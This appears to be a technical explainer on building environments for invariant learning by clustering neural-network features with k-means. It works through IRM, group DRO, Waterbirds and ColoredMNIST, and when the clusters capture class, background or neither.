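# Clustering learned features into environments for invariant learning: how it works and when it fails

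## What is an environment, and why would anyone have to infer one?

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training models that keep working when conditions change. They compare data from several conditions and train the model to use only patterns that hold under all of them. An environment is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, within which the relations between features and labels stay fixed. For example, an environment could be the scans from one hospital, the photographs from one country, or the records from one year.

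These methods need data that is already divided into environments, but most datasets have no such division. Researchers have therefore tried to divide the data with algorithms, often by clustering the features that a neural network extracts. To judge these attempts, we need some idea of what a recorded environment contributes.

### Spurious features and the Waterbirds dataset

A classifier predicts a label from an input such as an image. An invariant feature of the input has the same relation to the label in every environment. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. In a photograph of a bird, the shape of the bill is an invariant feature and the scenery behind the bird is a spurious one.

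*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for studying this problem that has become a standard test. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background does not help predict the label.

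Class and background together define four groups of very unequal size. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. These are conflicting examples, whose spurious feature points to the wrong label. Because conflicting examples are rare, a model can fail on them and still have high average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A standard image network reached 97.3% on average (weighting the groups as in the training set) and 60.0% in its worst group.

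That network came from ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \ \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs, $y_1$ to $y_n$ their labels, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. This formula does not distinguish lasting correlations from accidental ones. A rule based on the background alone is right on 95% of the training images, and a large network can memorise the rest. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) hypothesises that, in general, a machine trained to zero error learns a simple pattern that covers the majority and memorises the minority that contradicts it. Its example is a classifier that uses green and beige landscapes to tell cows from camels, and then fails on cows at the beach.

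The Waterbirds experiments fit this account well. After full training, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the data, which leaves little time for memorising, accuracy in the worst group was 7.1% on training images and 6.7% on test images, although average test accuracy was 93.8%. By then the network had apparently learned something close to classifying birds by background alone.

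The usual explanation for why a network learns the background before the bird is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complex ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data and under a condition on the two features, that a network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add that the amount of data matters. In their theory, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity of the rule. Waterbirds has so few conflicting images that switching to the bird improves prediction only slightly.

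### Invariant risk minimisation

More data of the same kind would not help much, since the background would still predict the correct label 95% of the time, but data from somewhere else might. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs collected in two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one collection and 90% in the other. Pasture predicts "cow" in both, but not equally well. This difference is evidence that the link is spurious, and pooling the collections hides it.

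Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the data on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \ \sum_{e \in T} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } v \text{ and every } e \in T$$

$T$ is the set of training environments and $e$ is one of them. $\Phi$ is the representation, a function that turns an input into features, and $w$ is the classifier that turns those features into a prediction. $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. $R^e$ is the risk, or expected loss, in environment $e$, and $v$ is any alternative classifier. The first part of the formula is the usual goal of low loss. The constraint adds that no alternative classifier on the same features can have lower risk than $w$ in any training environment. If $\Phi$ keeps the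 pasture as a feature, the best classifier for the 90% country puts more weight on it than the best classifier for the 80% country, so no single $w$ is optimal in both and the constraint rules out that representation.

With the cross-entropy loss (the usual one for classification) and no restriction on the form of $w$, the constraint is equivalent to $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, as Lopez-Paz notes. This means that once the features $\Phi(X)$ are known, knowing which environment $E$ an example came from does not improve the prediction of its label $Y$.

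The constrained problem is hard to solve, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a substitute, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \ \sum_{e \in T} \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, g_e^2 \right), \qquad g_e = \left. \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right|_{w=1}$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and its output is a score for the label. The classifier $w$ is now a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies the score. The gradient $g_e$ of the risk with respect to $w$ at that value measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if we scaled all the scores up or down slightly. If scaling would lower the loss, the scores have the wrong size for that environment and the squared gradient is positive. The penalty has weight $\lambda \geq 0$. When $\lambda = 0$ and the environments are of equal size, the objective reduces to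 ERM.

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), is one of two other methods that often appear alongside IRM. It penalises the variance of the risks $R^e$ across environments, so training favours predictors with equal risk in every environment. A predictor that relies on an unstable feature has lower risk where that feature is more reliable, which raises the variance and therefore the penalty.

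Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group, $\max_g R^g$, where $g$ runs over groups such as the four in Waterbirds. It needs a group label for every training example. In large networks, it also needs strong limits on how closely the model can fit the training data. With such limits, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%.

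Groups and environments are easy to confuse. Every image in a group, such as "waterbirds on land", has the same label, whereas an environment normally contains all four groups, and therefore both labels, in proportions that vary between environments.

### A running example: ColoredMNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a toy problem that nearly all later work on inferred environments has reused. It starts from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1, then randomly flipped a quarter of these labels, so the digit's shape matches the final label 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

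The two training environments are equally large, so colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled data. For a given label, shape and colour match independently, so the probability of each combination is the product of their separate probabilities. The last column lists the pooled values from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022).

| What matches the label | Environment with colour at 90% | Environment with colour at 80% | Pooled |
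|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.0375 |

Adding the first two rows gives the probability that the label agrees with the shape, which is 0.675 + 0.075 = 0.75 in one environment and 0.600 + 0.150 = 0.75 in the other. Since the two labels are about equally common, this is also the probability of the label given the shape, so P(label | shape) is the same in both environments. Adding the first and third rows gives the probability that the label agrees with the colour, which is 0.90 in one environment and 0.80 in the other. P(label | colour) therefore differs between environments, so colour is spurious by the definition above.

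The pooled column doesn't show this difference, and colour looks like the better feature. Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the pooled examples, and colour is right in about 65% of those (0.2125 out of 0.325). The most accurate rule for the pooled data is therefore to follow colour and ignore shape.

The IRM penalty reverses this preference, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a classifier uses only colour and predicts the label with the 85% confidence that the pooled data justify. Its score is $h = \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ in favour of the label that the colour suggests. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient of its risk at $w = 1$ is $h\,(0.85 - p_e)$, where $p_e$ is the share of examples in environment $e$ whose colour matches the label. The gradient is −0.087 where $p_e = 0.9$ and +0.087 where $p_e = 0.8$. The scores are too small for the first environment and too large for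 the second, so no single rescaling can correct both. For a classifier that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, the gradient is $\ln 3 \times (0.75 - 0.75) = 0$ in both environments.

ERM still selects the colour classifier, which has an average loss of 0.42 against 0.56 for the shape classifier. The penalty on the colour classifier is only about 0.015 when summed over the two environments, so of these two classifiers, shape has the lower penalised loss only once $\lambda$ passes about 19.

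The results for real networks roughly matched the arithmetic. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% at test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, not far below the 73.0% of a network given only grey images, and so unable to use colour. The expected accuracy of any model that relies on shape alone is at most 75%.

ColoredMNIST is a favourable case, though, because its designers varied the colour correlation between environments and recorded each image's environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) sets up similar conditions for text, creating shortcuts in three ways in each of three datasets. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The advantage tended to shrink as the gap between the two training environments narrowed. With no gap,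 IRM reduces to ERM, because identical environments contain no evidence that any correlation is unstable.

On benchmarks with ordinary recorded domains, the advantage mostly disappears. On PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* lists 85.7% for ERM, 84.4% for IRM and 85.8% for V-REx. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now calls the evidence for its superiority over ERM "limited". Part of the problem is optimisation. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the invariance it is designed for. The environments can also be too few or fail to expose the spurious feature, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. So when invariant learning fails on inferred environments, the inference is not necessarily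 the cause.

### Why the labels are missing

Often someone had the environment labels and discarded them. The NIST data used to make MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, and the writers could have served as environments. The makers of MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that this discards the information about what is stable from one writer to the next. The same loss occurs whenever someone merges data from several sources and drops the column that names the source.

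Other datasets never had a column recording the environment. Images scraped from the web come from many sites, cameras and countries, and it is unclear which of these differences should define an environment. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2022) raise this difficulty for data in general in *Decorr*. To predict income from personal records, one could divide people by gender, age, education or date of collection, and nothing in the data shows which division is right. Even a division that comes with the dataset may be a poor one for invariant learning.

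Medical images can also contain artefacts that nobody has noticed. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, describe a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which almost half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, show a coloured patch that hospital staff had stuck on the patient's skin. A classifier can therefore recognise many benign lesions from the patch alone. Rulers and surgical marks can also become shortcuts. To build environments by hand, someone would have to know about every such artefact in advance and pay medical experts to label it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several alternatives that correct a model relying on an artefact, and all but one of them also require group labels.

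Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, call data without a given partition into environments the "more common setting". The remaining option for such data is to construct pseudo-environments, which are subsets that an algorithm produces to stand in for the missing recorded environments.

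## How do feature extraction and k-means turn a dataset into environments?

A simple way to construct pseudo-environments is to extract features from each example with a neural network, cluster the examples by those features, and treat each cluster as an environment. The clustering algorithm is usually k-means. Published methods follow these steps but differ in the details, which largely determine which examples end up in each cluster.

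### The procedure

Written out in full, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train a reference model on the labelled data, usually by ERM, or borrow a network that someone else trained on other data.
2. Run every training input $x_i$ through this network and record the activations of one chosen layer. Each example is now a vector of features, $z_i$.
3. Standardise the features, so that no dimension dominates merely because its numbers are larger, and reduce the number of dimensions.
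4. Choose K and run k-means on the vectors.
5. Attach the cluster number $c_i$ to the original example, so that $(x_i, y_i)$ becomes $(x_i, y_i, c_i)$.
6. Train a second model on the original inputs, using a method that takes $c_i$ as an environment or group label.

Some methods skip step 3. After training, the second model usually predicts from the input alone and no longer needs the clusters.

*C-DIRA* (Inoshita, 2025) applies the procedure to photographs of distracted drivers. It takes features from MobileNetV3, a small image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It averages these features over each image and runs k-means with K = 30 to get clusters that are supposed to capture the driver's appearance and the background. The final model is then trained so that its features do not reveal an image's cluster. Without this part of the training, accuracy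 fell from 99.2% to 98.7%, but a plain MobileNetV3 reached 99.5%, so the benefit is doubtful. The same drivers may appear in both the training and test sets, which makes this a weak test of performance on unfamiliar drivers.

Clustering takes little time compared with training the models. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022), clusters a reference model's features and then trains a second model with group DRO. On Waterbirds, training the reference model took 90 minutes, clustering took one minute, and training the second model took 91 minutes.

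### The k-means objective

K-means divides $n$ vectors into K clusters and gives each cluster a centre $\mu_k$. It looks for the assignments and centres that minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters:

$$\min_{c,\,\mu} \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i - \mu_{c_i} \rVert^2, \qquad c_i \in \{1, \dots, K\}$$

The algorithm starts from K initial centres, often chosen at random, and alternates two steps:

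1. Assignment: put each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre, $c_i = \arg\min_k \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$.
2. Update: move each centre $\mu_k$ to the mean of the vectors in its cluster.

Suppose four examples have a single feature with values 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the initial centres are 0 and 1. The first assignment gives the clusters {0} and {1, 9, 10}, with a total squared distance of 145. The centres then move to the cluster means, 0 and 6.67, and the example at 1 switches clusters. The centres move again, to 0.5 and 9.5, and the total drops to 1. Neither reassigning examples nor moving centres can raise the total, so the algorithm eventually stops, though not always at the lowest possible total. A common variant, k-means++, spreads out the initial centres to make a bad result less likely.

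The label $y_i$ does not appear in the objective, so k-means ignores the relations between features and labels that define an environment. Liao and colleagues therefore object that k-means has no clear theoretical justification for this purpose. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) clusters trajectories and keeps the alternating assignment and update steps. Its update step refits network parameters to minimise the prediction error on the trajectories in each cluster, instead of averaging their positions. The paper proves that the total loss never rises from one round to the next.

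### Choosing the features

Early layers of an image network respond mostly to colours, edges and textures, and late layers mostly encode what distinguishes the classes. Matsuura and Harada (2020) wanted clusters that reflect image style, so in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* they used statistics from early layers. They warn that clustering a model's features may otherwise separate the object categories. Sohoni and colleagues looked for subgroups within each class, using features from the last layer before the output.

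Another option is to remove the class information from late features. Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) do this in *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the features vary most. They assume that the first few directions mainly separate the classes and the last ones are mostly noise, so they cluster on those in between. On PACS, dropping the first directions made the class much harder to predict from the remaining features and the domain slightly easier. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 69.4% with the PCA step, 68.5% without it and 68.0% for ERM.

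These gains do not show that the clusters would work as environments. Thomas and colleagues give the classifier the centre of each example's cluster as an extra input, so it can adapt to that cluster. Invariant learning would instead train the classifier to rely only on patterns that hold in every cluster.

The timing of the extraction also varies. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) clusters the network's outputs during the first few epochs (passes through the data). If the network learns simple features first, its outputs at that stage should depend mainly on the spurious feature. In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) wait until the reference model has trained for 100 epochs.

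The features can come from a network trained on the task or from one pretrained on other data, and neither is consistently better. Training on the task emphasises whatever helps predict the label, including any shortcut, whereas pretrained features cover the image more broadly. Sohoni and colleagues tried both on four datasets, and pretrained features gave better final results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, but worse results on the other three. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, the gain over ERM depended on which pretrained network they used. It averaged 1.3 percentage points with a network trained on ImageNet and about 2 points with two networks that had broader training.

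### Choosing how to cluster

If k-means runs on all the data together, the clusters may reproduce the labels, because the classes may be the most distinct groups. Seo et al. and Sohoni et al. avoid this by clustering each class separately. Each cluster then has a single label and resembles a group, such as "waterbirds on land", more than an environment. Building environments requires combining clusters from different classes, but k-means does not match clusters across classes. For example, cluster 1 of the waterbirds may have land backgrounds while cluster 1 of the landbirds has water backgrounds.

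Liao and colleagues raise another objection to using the label in the split. When labels are noisy, two examples with identical features can end up in different environments only because their labels differ by chance. The relation between features and label then differs between environments because of noise alone. They expect this to matter less for images, which usually determine their label, than for tabular data.

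Ordinary k-means is hard, meaning that each example belongs to exactly one cluster. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Coping with Change*, use a soft version for telling apart similar species and feed the result into an IRM penalty. They minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik}\, \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{ik} = 1$$

where $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to cluster $k$. Soft assignment avoids forcing a borderline example entirely into one cluster. However, the formula alone does not produce soft clusters. For fixed centres, the sum is smallest when each example puts all its weight on the nearest centre, which is hard k-means again. A soft method therefore needs an additional rule that keeps the probabilities spread out.

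Features change during training, so some methods repeat the clustering. Thomas and colleagues compared three schedules on PACS. Clustering after every epoch and clustering at epochs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other. Clustering only three times improved very little on the baseline.

Repeating the clustering causes a problem because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Cluster 3 in one round may become cluster 7 in the next, even if its members stay the same. This doesn't affect the IRM penalty, which is a sum over environments in any order, but it disrupts any method that learns something for each cluster number. Matsuura and Harada renumber the clusters after every epoch to match the previous numbering as closely as possible. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) warns that inconsistent numbers can make training collapse.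 It stores a prototype of each cluster centre and updates it gradually.

The user also has to choose K. A common guide is the silhouette score, which for example $i$ is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the other members of its cluster, and $b(i)$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the members of the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean compact, well-separated clusters. Inoshita chose K = 30 because it had the highest average score among the values tried. Sohoni and colleagues try values of K from 2 to 10 in each class, then look for smaller clusters inside the ones they find. But a higher score does not always mean more useful clusters. On CelebA, the borrowed features gave Sohoni and colleagues better final results despite having a lower silhouette score.

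The best K can be much larger than the number of recorded domains. Thomas and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over PACS and another benchmark, rose until K was eight times the number of classes and then fell. PACS has seven classes, so this means 56 clusters for training data from three domains. Ye and colleagues chose K = 5 for a dataset of 200 bird species, but values from 2 to 6 made little difference, with accuracies between 90.8% and 91.3% at their largest batch size. They suggest that a larger K eventually does harm because each environment has too few examples.

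### Three uses for the cluster numbers

The first use of the clusters is to replace recorded environments in an invariance penalty such as IRMv1 or V-REx. The ideal result is $Y \perp C \mid \Phi(X)$, where $C$ is the cluster index. The penalty can remove a spurious feature only if that feature's relation to the label differs between clusters. The relation between the invariant features and the label must stay the same, or the penalty will act against those features too. Each cluster should also contain both labels.

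The clusters cannot be very small. In each of ColoredMNIST's two training environments, the share of digits whose colour matches the label differs from the pooled share by only 5 percentage points. In a random sample of 50 digits, chance alone typically shifts this share by about 5 points ($\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 50} \approx 0.05$), so with clusters of that size, noise would affect the penalty about as much as a real difference.

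Group DRO uses the clusters as its groups, and it needs clusters that collect the examples on which the model does badly. A cluster can have a single label, because group DRO does not compare how features relate to labels. For example, the 56 waterbirds on land are only 5% of all waterbirds, so their losses barely affect the average for the class. In a cluster with 56 other waterbirds, their losses would have half the weight in the average, so even an imperfect cluster can help. But a cluster of mislabelled images could also have the highest loss and dominate training. Very small clusters make training unstable, so Sohoni and colleagues set a minimum size.

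Seo and colleagues use a related scheme that weights each example by its cluster's average loss divided by the cluster's size. Small clusters therefore gain influence even when their loss is not the highest.

Adversarial training tries to hide the cluster from the features. A second classifier, the discriminator $D$, learns to predict the cluster number from $\Phi(X)$, while the main network learns to predict the label and make the discriminator fail:

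$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \ \max_{D} \ \left( L_{\text{label}}(w \circ \Phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{cluster}}(D \circ \Phi) \right)$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ and $L_{\text{cluster}}$ are the cross-entropy losses for predicting the label and the cluster. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the features and the discriminator passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ during backpropagation. The two networks can then train together, with the discriminator trained to lower $L_{\text{cluster}}$ and the main network trained to raise it.

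The ideal result is $\Phi(X) \perp C$, meaning the features contain no information about the cluster. This is harmless only if the labels occur in similar proportions in every cluster. If one cluster is mostly waterbirds and another mostly landbirds, any feature that identifies the bird also predicts the cluster, and training will penalize it. If each class is clustered separately, the cluster number determines the label, so features that contain no information about the cluster cannot predict the label at all. In Waterbirds, clusters that follow the background would cause a milder version of the same problem, because background and class nearly always match.

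### From latent domains to "Unshuffling Data"

Researchers were looking for hidden groups in data before IRM. Much of the early work concerned domain adaptation, in which the researcher has examples from the target conditions, where the model will operate. *Compound Domain Generalization via Meta-Knowledge Encoding* (2022) describes several approaches. Hoffman and colleagues separated the domains by hierarchical clustering, while Gong and colleagues looked for domains that were distinct from one another and learnable. Mancini and colleagues, in *Boosting Domain Adaptation by Discovering Latent Domains* (2018), added a side branch to the network that assigns each training example to a latent domain. Matsuura and Harada then used k-means without any data from the target conditions. *Discover, Hallucinate, and Adapt* (2021) later used k-means for domain adaptation, splitting target images by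 style.

*Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) was an early test of clusters as environments for invariant learning. The task was visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. The dataset, VQA-CP, was built to have a different relation between question type and answer in the training and test sets. The most common answer to questions that begin "What sport" is tennis in training and skiing at test, so a model that guesses from the question's wording does badly at test.

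Teney and colleagues applied k-means to lists of zeros and ones recording which words each question contained, rather than to learned features. They compared questions by cosine similarity, which depends on the words they share. They then distributed the clusters at random over a smaller number of environments, so each environment contained several clusters. The final model had one feature extractor for all environments and a separate linear classifier for each, with a penalty on the variance of the classifiers' weights. At test time it used the average of these weights.

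The table gives accuracy in percent on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. The validation questions come from the same distribution as the training data.

| Environments | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.74 | 43.33 |
| Random split | 53.34 | 43.51 |
| Clusters of questions | 54.10 | 46.35 |
| Recorded question types | 53.87 | 47.60 |

The clusters gave about 70% of the improvement that the recorded question types gave, and accuracy tended to be higher when the clusters matched those types more closely. The random split gave almost no improvement, so the gain from the clusters did not come from the training method alone.

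The experiment also depended on prior knowledge, because Teney and colleagues chose to cluster the questions knowing that a model should not rely too heavily on a question's general form, the shortcut that VQA-CP tests. Replacing the word lists with averaged word embeddings, which are learned features, gave slightly worse results. Clustering on the answers, the image features, or combinations of these with the question words failed on both the validation and test data.

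## Which structure does k-means pick when the features contain several?

Teney and colleagues gave k-means only the words of the questions, so their clusters could only reflect the wording. Features from an image network usually contain several structures at once. *CoTeMIC* (2026), which deals with grouping the same images in more than one way, uses 105 photographs of apples, bananas and grapes. They can be sorted into three groups by species or three different groups by colour, and both groupings are valid. In Waterbirds, k-means could group the photographs by class, background, or an unlabelled property such as brightness.

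The best split under the k-means objective is the one that most reduces the total squared distance between points and their cluster centers, regardless of what the split represents. We can calculate this split for K = 2.

### The arithmetic of one split

With a single cluster, the centre is the mean of all the examples. Suppose we split them into two clusters with shares $p$ and $1-p$ of the examples and centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The average squared distance between an example and its centre then falls by

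$$p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

For the values 0, 1, 9 and 10 from the earlier example, the average squared distance from the overall mean is 20.5. The clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10} have centres 9 apart, so the split removes 0.5 × 0.5 × 9² = 20.25 and leaves 0.25.

Now suppose the features contain two tight groups, with shares $p$ and $1-p$, at a distance $d$ from each other. The examples also vary along another direction that has nothing to do with the groups, and their values there follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $s$. With K = 2, k-means can separate the groups or cut the Gaussian direction in half:

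- Separating the groups removes $p(1-p)d^2$.
- Halving the Gaussian direction gives two halves whose means each lie $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s \approx 0.80s$ from the middle. The centres are therefore 1.60$s$ apart, and the cut removes $\tfrac{1}{4}(1.60s)^2 \approx 0.64s^2$.

In *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) prove the second result for Gaussian data with any number of dimensions. The best split into two clusters removes $2/\pi$ (about 0.64) of the variance along the widest direction. So $s$ is the standard deviation along that direction, and the narrower directions do not affect the comparison.

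Separating the groups is the better split when $p(1-p)d^2 > 0.64s^2$:

| Share of the smaller group | Squared distance that separating the groups removes | Distance $d$ at which this becomes the better split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25$d^2$ | 1.6$s$ |
| 20% | 0.16$d^2$ | 2.0$s$ |
| 5% | 0.048$d^2$ | 3.7$s$ |
| 1.2% | 0.012$d^2$ | 7.4$s$ |

The last two rows correspond to the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. They make up 1.2% of all training images and 5% of the waterbirds. The 5% figure matters when k-means runs on each class separately.

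The calculation assumes that the groups have little spread along the line joining them. K-means puts its boundary halfway between the two centres, so if the groups are wide, some members end up on the wrong side. If one group is also much larger, the best cut may run through the middle of it.

### Class, background or something else

About 23% of the training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds, and about 26% have a water background. The factor $p(1-p)$ is therefore nearly the same for the class (0.18) and the background (0.19), so k-means will tend to split the images by whichever attribute has its two groups farther apart in the chosen features. Training a network to classify birds pushes the classes apart in its last layer, which favours a split by class.

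Early and late layers of the same network can give very different clusters. In *DualToken* (2025), k-means grouped photographs mainly by colour and texture when run on the 6th layer of SigLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and mainly by content when run on the 26th. The training task also matters. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) applied k-means to features from a network trained only to remove noise from images. One cluster contained athletes and dogs on grass, and another contained various sea creatures against a blue background.

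Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, measured how strongly backgrounds affect clusters. They used photographs with each object placed on a background from another picture, and scored the match between clusters and object classes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), averaging over six clustering methods. For a network trained with class labels, the score was 71 with backgrounds from pictures of the same class and 60 with backgrounds from random pictures. For a network of the same design trained without labels, the scores were 58 and 40. Backgrounds therefore influenced the clusters in both networks, but object class clearly did too.

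### Scaling and whitening

Multiplying a feature by 3 multiplies its variance by 9, and that alone can change which split k-means picks. Standardising each feature, as in step 3 of the procedure, only partly solves this problem. If 50 standardised features all rise and fall together with brightness, the direction that combines them has a variance of 50, compared with 1 for a feature that varies independently.

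In *K-CLUE*, Vieira, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in deep features. They wanted to separate cell nuclei in breast tumour images into those with and without Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. A stain colours the nuclei with Ki67 brown and the others blue. They extracted features with seven pretrained networks, reduced the dimensions with PCA and ran k-means with K = 2. The F1 score for Ki67-positive nuclei, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 50.4% to 94.5% depending on the network.

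A linear classifier trained on the same features with the true labels could tell the two kinds of nuclei apart almost perfectly for all seven networks, so even the networks with low scores had kept the information. The networks differed in what their widest direction followed. In the four that clustered well, it followed the brown stain most closely. In the worst one, it followed the size of the nucleus, and the stain appeared mainly in the second-widest direction. Across the seven networks, the correlation between the F1 score and how closely the widest direction followed the stain was 0.955.

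Vieira and colleagues then whitened the features by rescaling every PCA direction to a variance of 1. The worst score rose from 50.4% to 94.2%, and the gap between the best and worst networks shrank from 44 points to 1. When they applied the rescaling gradually, the scores of the failing networks stayed low over most of the range and then rose by more than 30 points in a single step. Such a jump is expected from the arithmetic above, because the best split changes abruptly when one direction overtakes another.

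Whitening removes $s$ from the comparison, so the original width of the other directions no longer matters. Suppose the groups have a standard deviation of $t$ along the line that joins them. After whitening, separating them removes a share $p(1-p)d^2 / (p(1-p)d^2 + t^2)$ of the variance in that direction, while halving a Gaussian direction still removes 0.64. Separating the groups is then the better split once $d$ exceeds about 2.6$t$ for equal groups, or 6.1$t$ for a 5% minority. This favours distinct groups of any kind, so k-means on whitened features will find the classes if they form the most distinct groups. Whitening also amplifies weak directions that contain only noise, which is one reason to discard them first. Vieira and colleagues kept only the directions that accounted for 90% of the variance.

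### Rare groups and outliers

Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, give a small example of how k-means misses rare groups. Their data consist of a long, thin cloud of 60 points and two distant points. Separating the two points leaves 67% of the total squared distance within the clusters, whereas cutting the cloud in half leaves 43%, so k-means cuts the cloud. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *External validation measures for K-means clustering*, call this tendency to produce clusters of similar size the "uniform effect".

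Using more clusters does not necessarily help. Keefe and Marron also clustered 551 kidney tumours by the activity of 12,478 genes. Three tumours lay clearly apart from the rest and might have been a rare subtype. With K = 2, k-means put them in a larger cluster, and with K = 3 it split a large cluster instead of isolating them.

The same could happen in Waterbirds. Landbirds on land make up about 73% of the training images, so halving that group along a direction with standard deviation $s$ removes 0.73 × 0.64$s^2$ ≈ 0.46$s^2$. Separating the 56 waterbirds on land from the other waterbirds removes only about 0.011$d^2$, which is less unless $d$ exceeds about 6.5$s$. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters in network features, even well-separated ones, and added a search for such clusters to GEORGE.

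In most recent experiments, unequal groups were harder to recover. In a simulation with three groups in *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026), k-means put fewer points in the wrong cluster as the group sizes became more equal. *Ensemble of Unsupervised Deep Learning for Clustering Imbalanced Tabular Data* (2026) reports mixed results on tabular data. When the class ratio changed from 1:1 to 1:15, the method that did best on balanced classes lost about 40% of its accuracy. Another method's scores rose, and k-means showed a similar but weaker pattern. The mixed results may be partly due to classes not always matching clusters. Hofmeyr (2026) points out in *ClusBench* that a class can consist of several clusters, and a cluster can contain several classes.

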